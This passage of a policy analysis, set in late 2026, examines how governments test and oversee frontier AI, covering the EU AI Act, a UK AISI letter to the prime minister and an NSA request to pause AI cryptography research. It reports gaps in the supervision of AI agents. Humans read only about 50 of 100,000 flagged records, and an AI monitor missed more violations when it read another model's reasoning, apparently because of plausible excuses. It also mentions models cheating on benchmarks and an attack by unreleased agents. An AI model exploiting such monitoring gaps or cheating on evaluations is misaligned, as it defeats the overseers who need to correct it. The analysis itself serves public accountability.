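The law has gaps. It applies to models that a company supplies in Europe, so it would not have covered Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations could use it. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Many of the AI Office's staff work on law and policy, so it may have to hire outside experts to use the access it can demand. By December 2026 the AI Office had held these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge them.

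In the United States, a House bill would put CAISSI into law. The executive branch created it, and a commerce secretary can currently rename or reorganise it at will. If the bill passed, only Congress could abolish it, but companies could still refuse to give it a model unless Congress also required them to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic both want a bigger testing unit, but a company can benefit from official testers without wanting them to have the power to reject a model. Amodei now favours giving testers that power, and Congress would have to decide whether the rest of the industry should accept it.

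| | Voluntary access | Access backed by law | Emergency and trade powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AISI's tests before release | EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | American export controls, June 2026 |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | Yes, at the risk of a large fine | No |
| Speed | Days, if the company agrees | Slower, since officials must follow a procedure | Days |
| What outsiders can check | Whatever the testers publish | The rules, and any court case | Very little |
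| Main weakness | Access can stop without notice | Misses models that nobody supplies in the market | Officials need not explain themselves |

A government could rely on voluntary access for routine tests, use the law when a company refuses, and keep emergency powers for a model that is already doing damage. Europe has the law but only a small technical staff. Britain has the staff it needs but no such law, and the events of November showed how much it could do without one.

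### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about AI systems that help build their successors. It drew on AISI's own tests and the companies' internal figures. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary, lists many of the numbers.

Each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic says that AI leads 26% of its research and development while people supervise, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures come from the companies, and the second depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as leading. But both are consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

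The numbers on supervision are more worrying. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automatic monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If 1% of the flagged records showed serious misconduct, there would be 1,000 such cases, but someone who read 50 records at random would have only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic's staff presumably pick the most alarming records, but that would improve the odds only if the monitor ranks them well.

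Using AI to supervise AI had problems too. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. This rose to 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses.

According to ai-monitor, AISI also told Burnham in the letter that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them, and may never release some of them. If so, testing before release comes late even when a company cooperates fully. The July attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models and, according to ai-monitor, involved about 700 agents.

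AISI wrote in its *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, that how far and how fast AI research will become automatic "is uncertain", and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI wrote that AI systems could eventually do most or all of the work of building the next generation, but only "in principle". The ai-monitor summary goes well beyond AISI's conclusions when it describes the letter as ending a comfortable lie about human control.

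### What Burnham did next

Burnham reacted within a day. He had AISI's letter published on 30 November and told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). He also announced the cabinet committee on AI.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would be based on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out the same day. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The table compares each guardrail with Britain's position when Burnham announced the compact.

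| Guardrail | What it would take | Britain's position on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in | Supervision that works on the newest models | AISI saw "significant limitations" in current methods |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | A duty to report | Burnham asked companies to be transparent |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Reliable access to models, including unreleased ones | Voluntary access, which had failed in September |
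| The public can trust that AI serves good ends and stays away from bad actors | Strong defences and policing | New money for cyber-defence, and a bill before Parliament |

The letter clearly helped to change what the government said, but its separate effect is hard to measure. Hackers had just attacked the benefits system, and Burnham had telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date, to ask how worried they were. Hearing much the same from his own scientists and two company heads gave the prime minister good reason to believe it.

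Burnham's announcements changed much less for the companies. The government has 200 staff working on the problem, but none of the announcements obliged a company to hand over a model, report an incident or slow down. Parliament could create a duty to report incidents without waiting for the G20, at least for companies that do business in Britain. The most concrete delay announced that day came from Anthropic, which put back its next model by six weeks without any legal obligation to do so. Amodei said the delay could grow if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

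Experts without authority can publicly warn a prime minister of a danger and quantify it, but they cannot decide what happens next. An agreement among the G20 would need the consent of the United States and China, and Britain has little power over either.

Findings also don't always reach the legislators who would have to pass a law. In July the Commons business committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained on 7 September that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs were away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. AISI had an excuse, since it spent part of that summer dealing with the incident in its own laboratory. But only Parliament could give AISI legal powers, so AISI harms its own interests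 by neglecting Parliament's committees.

### The cryptography request

In the same week, American officials were handling a finding in almost the opposite way. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, so the protection fails if somebody finds a shortcut. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but finding those primes from their product could take longer than anyone can wait.

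Over several months in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They told the American government. VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, also told officials of unexpectedly fast progress. None of the companies had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

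On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, and by 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA responded that it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources, though two news organisations reported it.

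The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" encryption, designed to withstand future quantum computers, relies on different mathematics and is unaffected. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

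They did, however, defend the research, endorsing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Some intelligence officials feared instead that China might steal the work. Both concerns are reasonable, but they lead to different policies. Defenders should learn about the weaknesses as early as possible if rivals are likely to find them anyway, but every extra researcher and stored file adds to the risk if rivals are more likely to steal the work. Which is more likely depends on how hard the discoveries were to make, and no outsider can judge that.

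This finding changed decisions quickly. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption and issued instructions for doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). VandeHei, who elsewhere criticises the secrecy, calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking".

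It also confused people. In its own notice on 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They could both be true, because a spy agency can store intercepted messages today and read them in five years, which matters a great deal for a military secret but hardly at all for a supermarket order. But the government did not explain this, and neither it nor the companies named an affected encryption method. The price of bitcoin, which relies on encryption, rose by about 3% after the joint statement but had fallen back by mid-afternoon.

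The missing evidence may not matter much to a bank's security manager, because the advice is to change to the new standards whichever older method was weak. But anyone deciding whether the NSA should be able to halt a line of research would need to know how serious the weaknesses were, what exactly the agency asked for, and whether the companies felt able to refuse.

The NSA's own interests make this more important. It protects American communications but also breaks other people's, so it could benefit from a weakness that only it and two companies understand. It has publicly advised everyone to stop using the affected encryption, which suggests that it doesn't want to exploit the flaws. But outsiders cannot see the evidence, so they have to infer its motives from its behaviour.

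### How outsiders could check secret decisions

VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly, which is believable given CAISSI's budget. If so, the American government's strongest technical judgement on AI comes from an organisation that usually publishes nothing. Under Executive Order 14409, its director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark had an error, such as counting a model's cheating as hacking skill, nobody outside the agency could notice.

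The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards and the models, while officials with security clearances still make the final decision. These centres already do secret work for the Pentagon and have the secure buildings it requires. Their contracts restrict work for anyone else, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A rural electricity cooperative could then check whether it qualifies for early access, and would not have to wonder whether partners are chosen for their political connections.

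An extra assessor would use up some of the 30 days, and people who have spent their careers on Pentagon contracts may share the NSA's assumptions. But a second assessment would still be useful, as AISI's tests in July showed. The government could also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took, and how many times it asked a company to delay or limit a release, without revealing any test questions. Congress could use the last figure to judge whether the scheme was still voluntary in practice.
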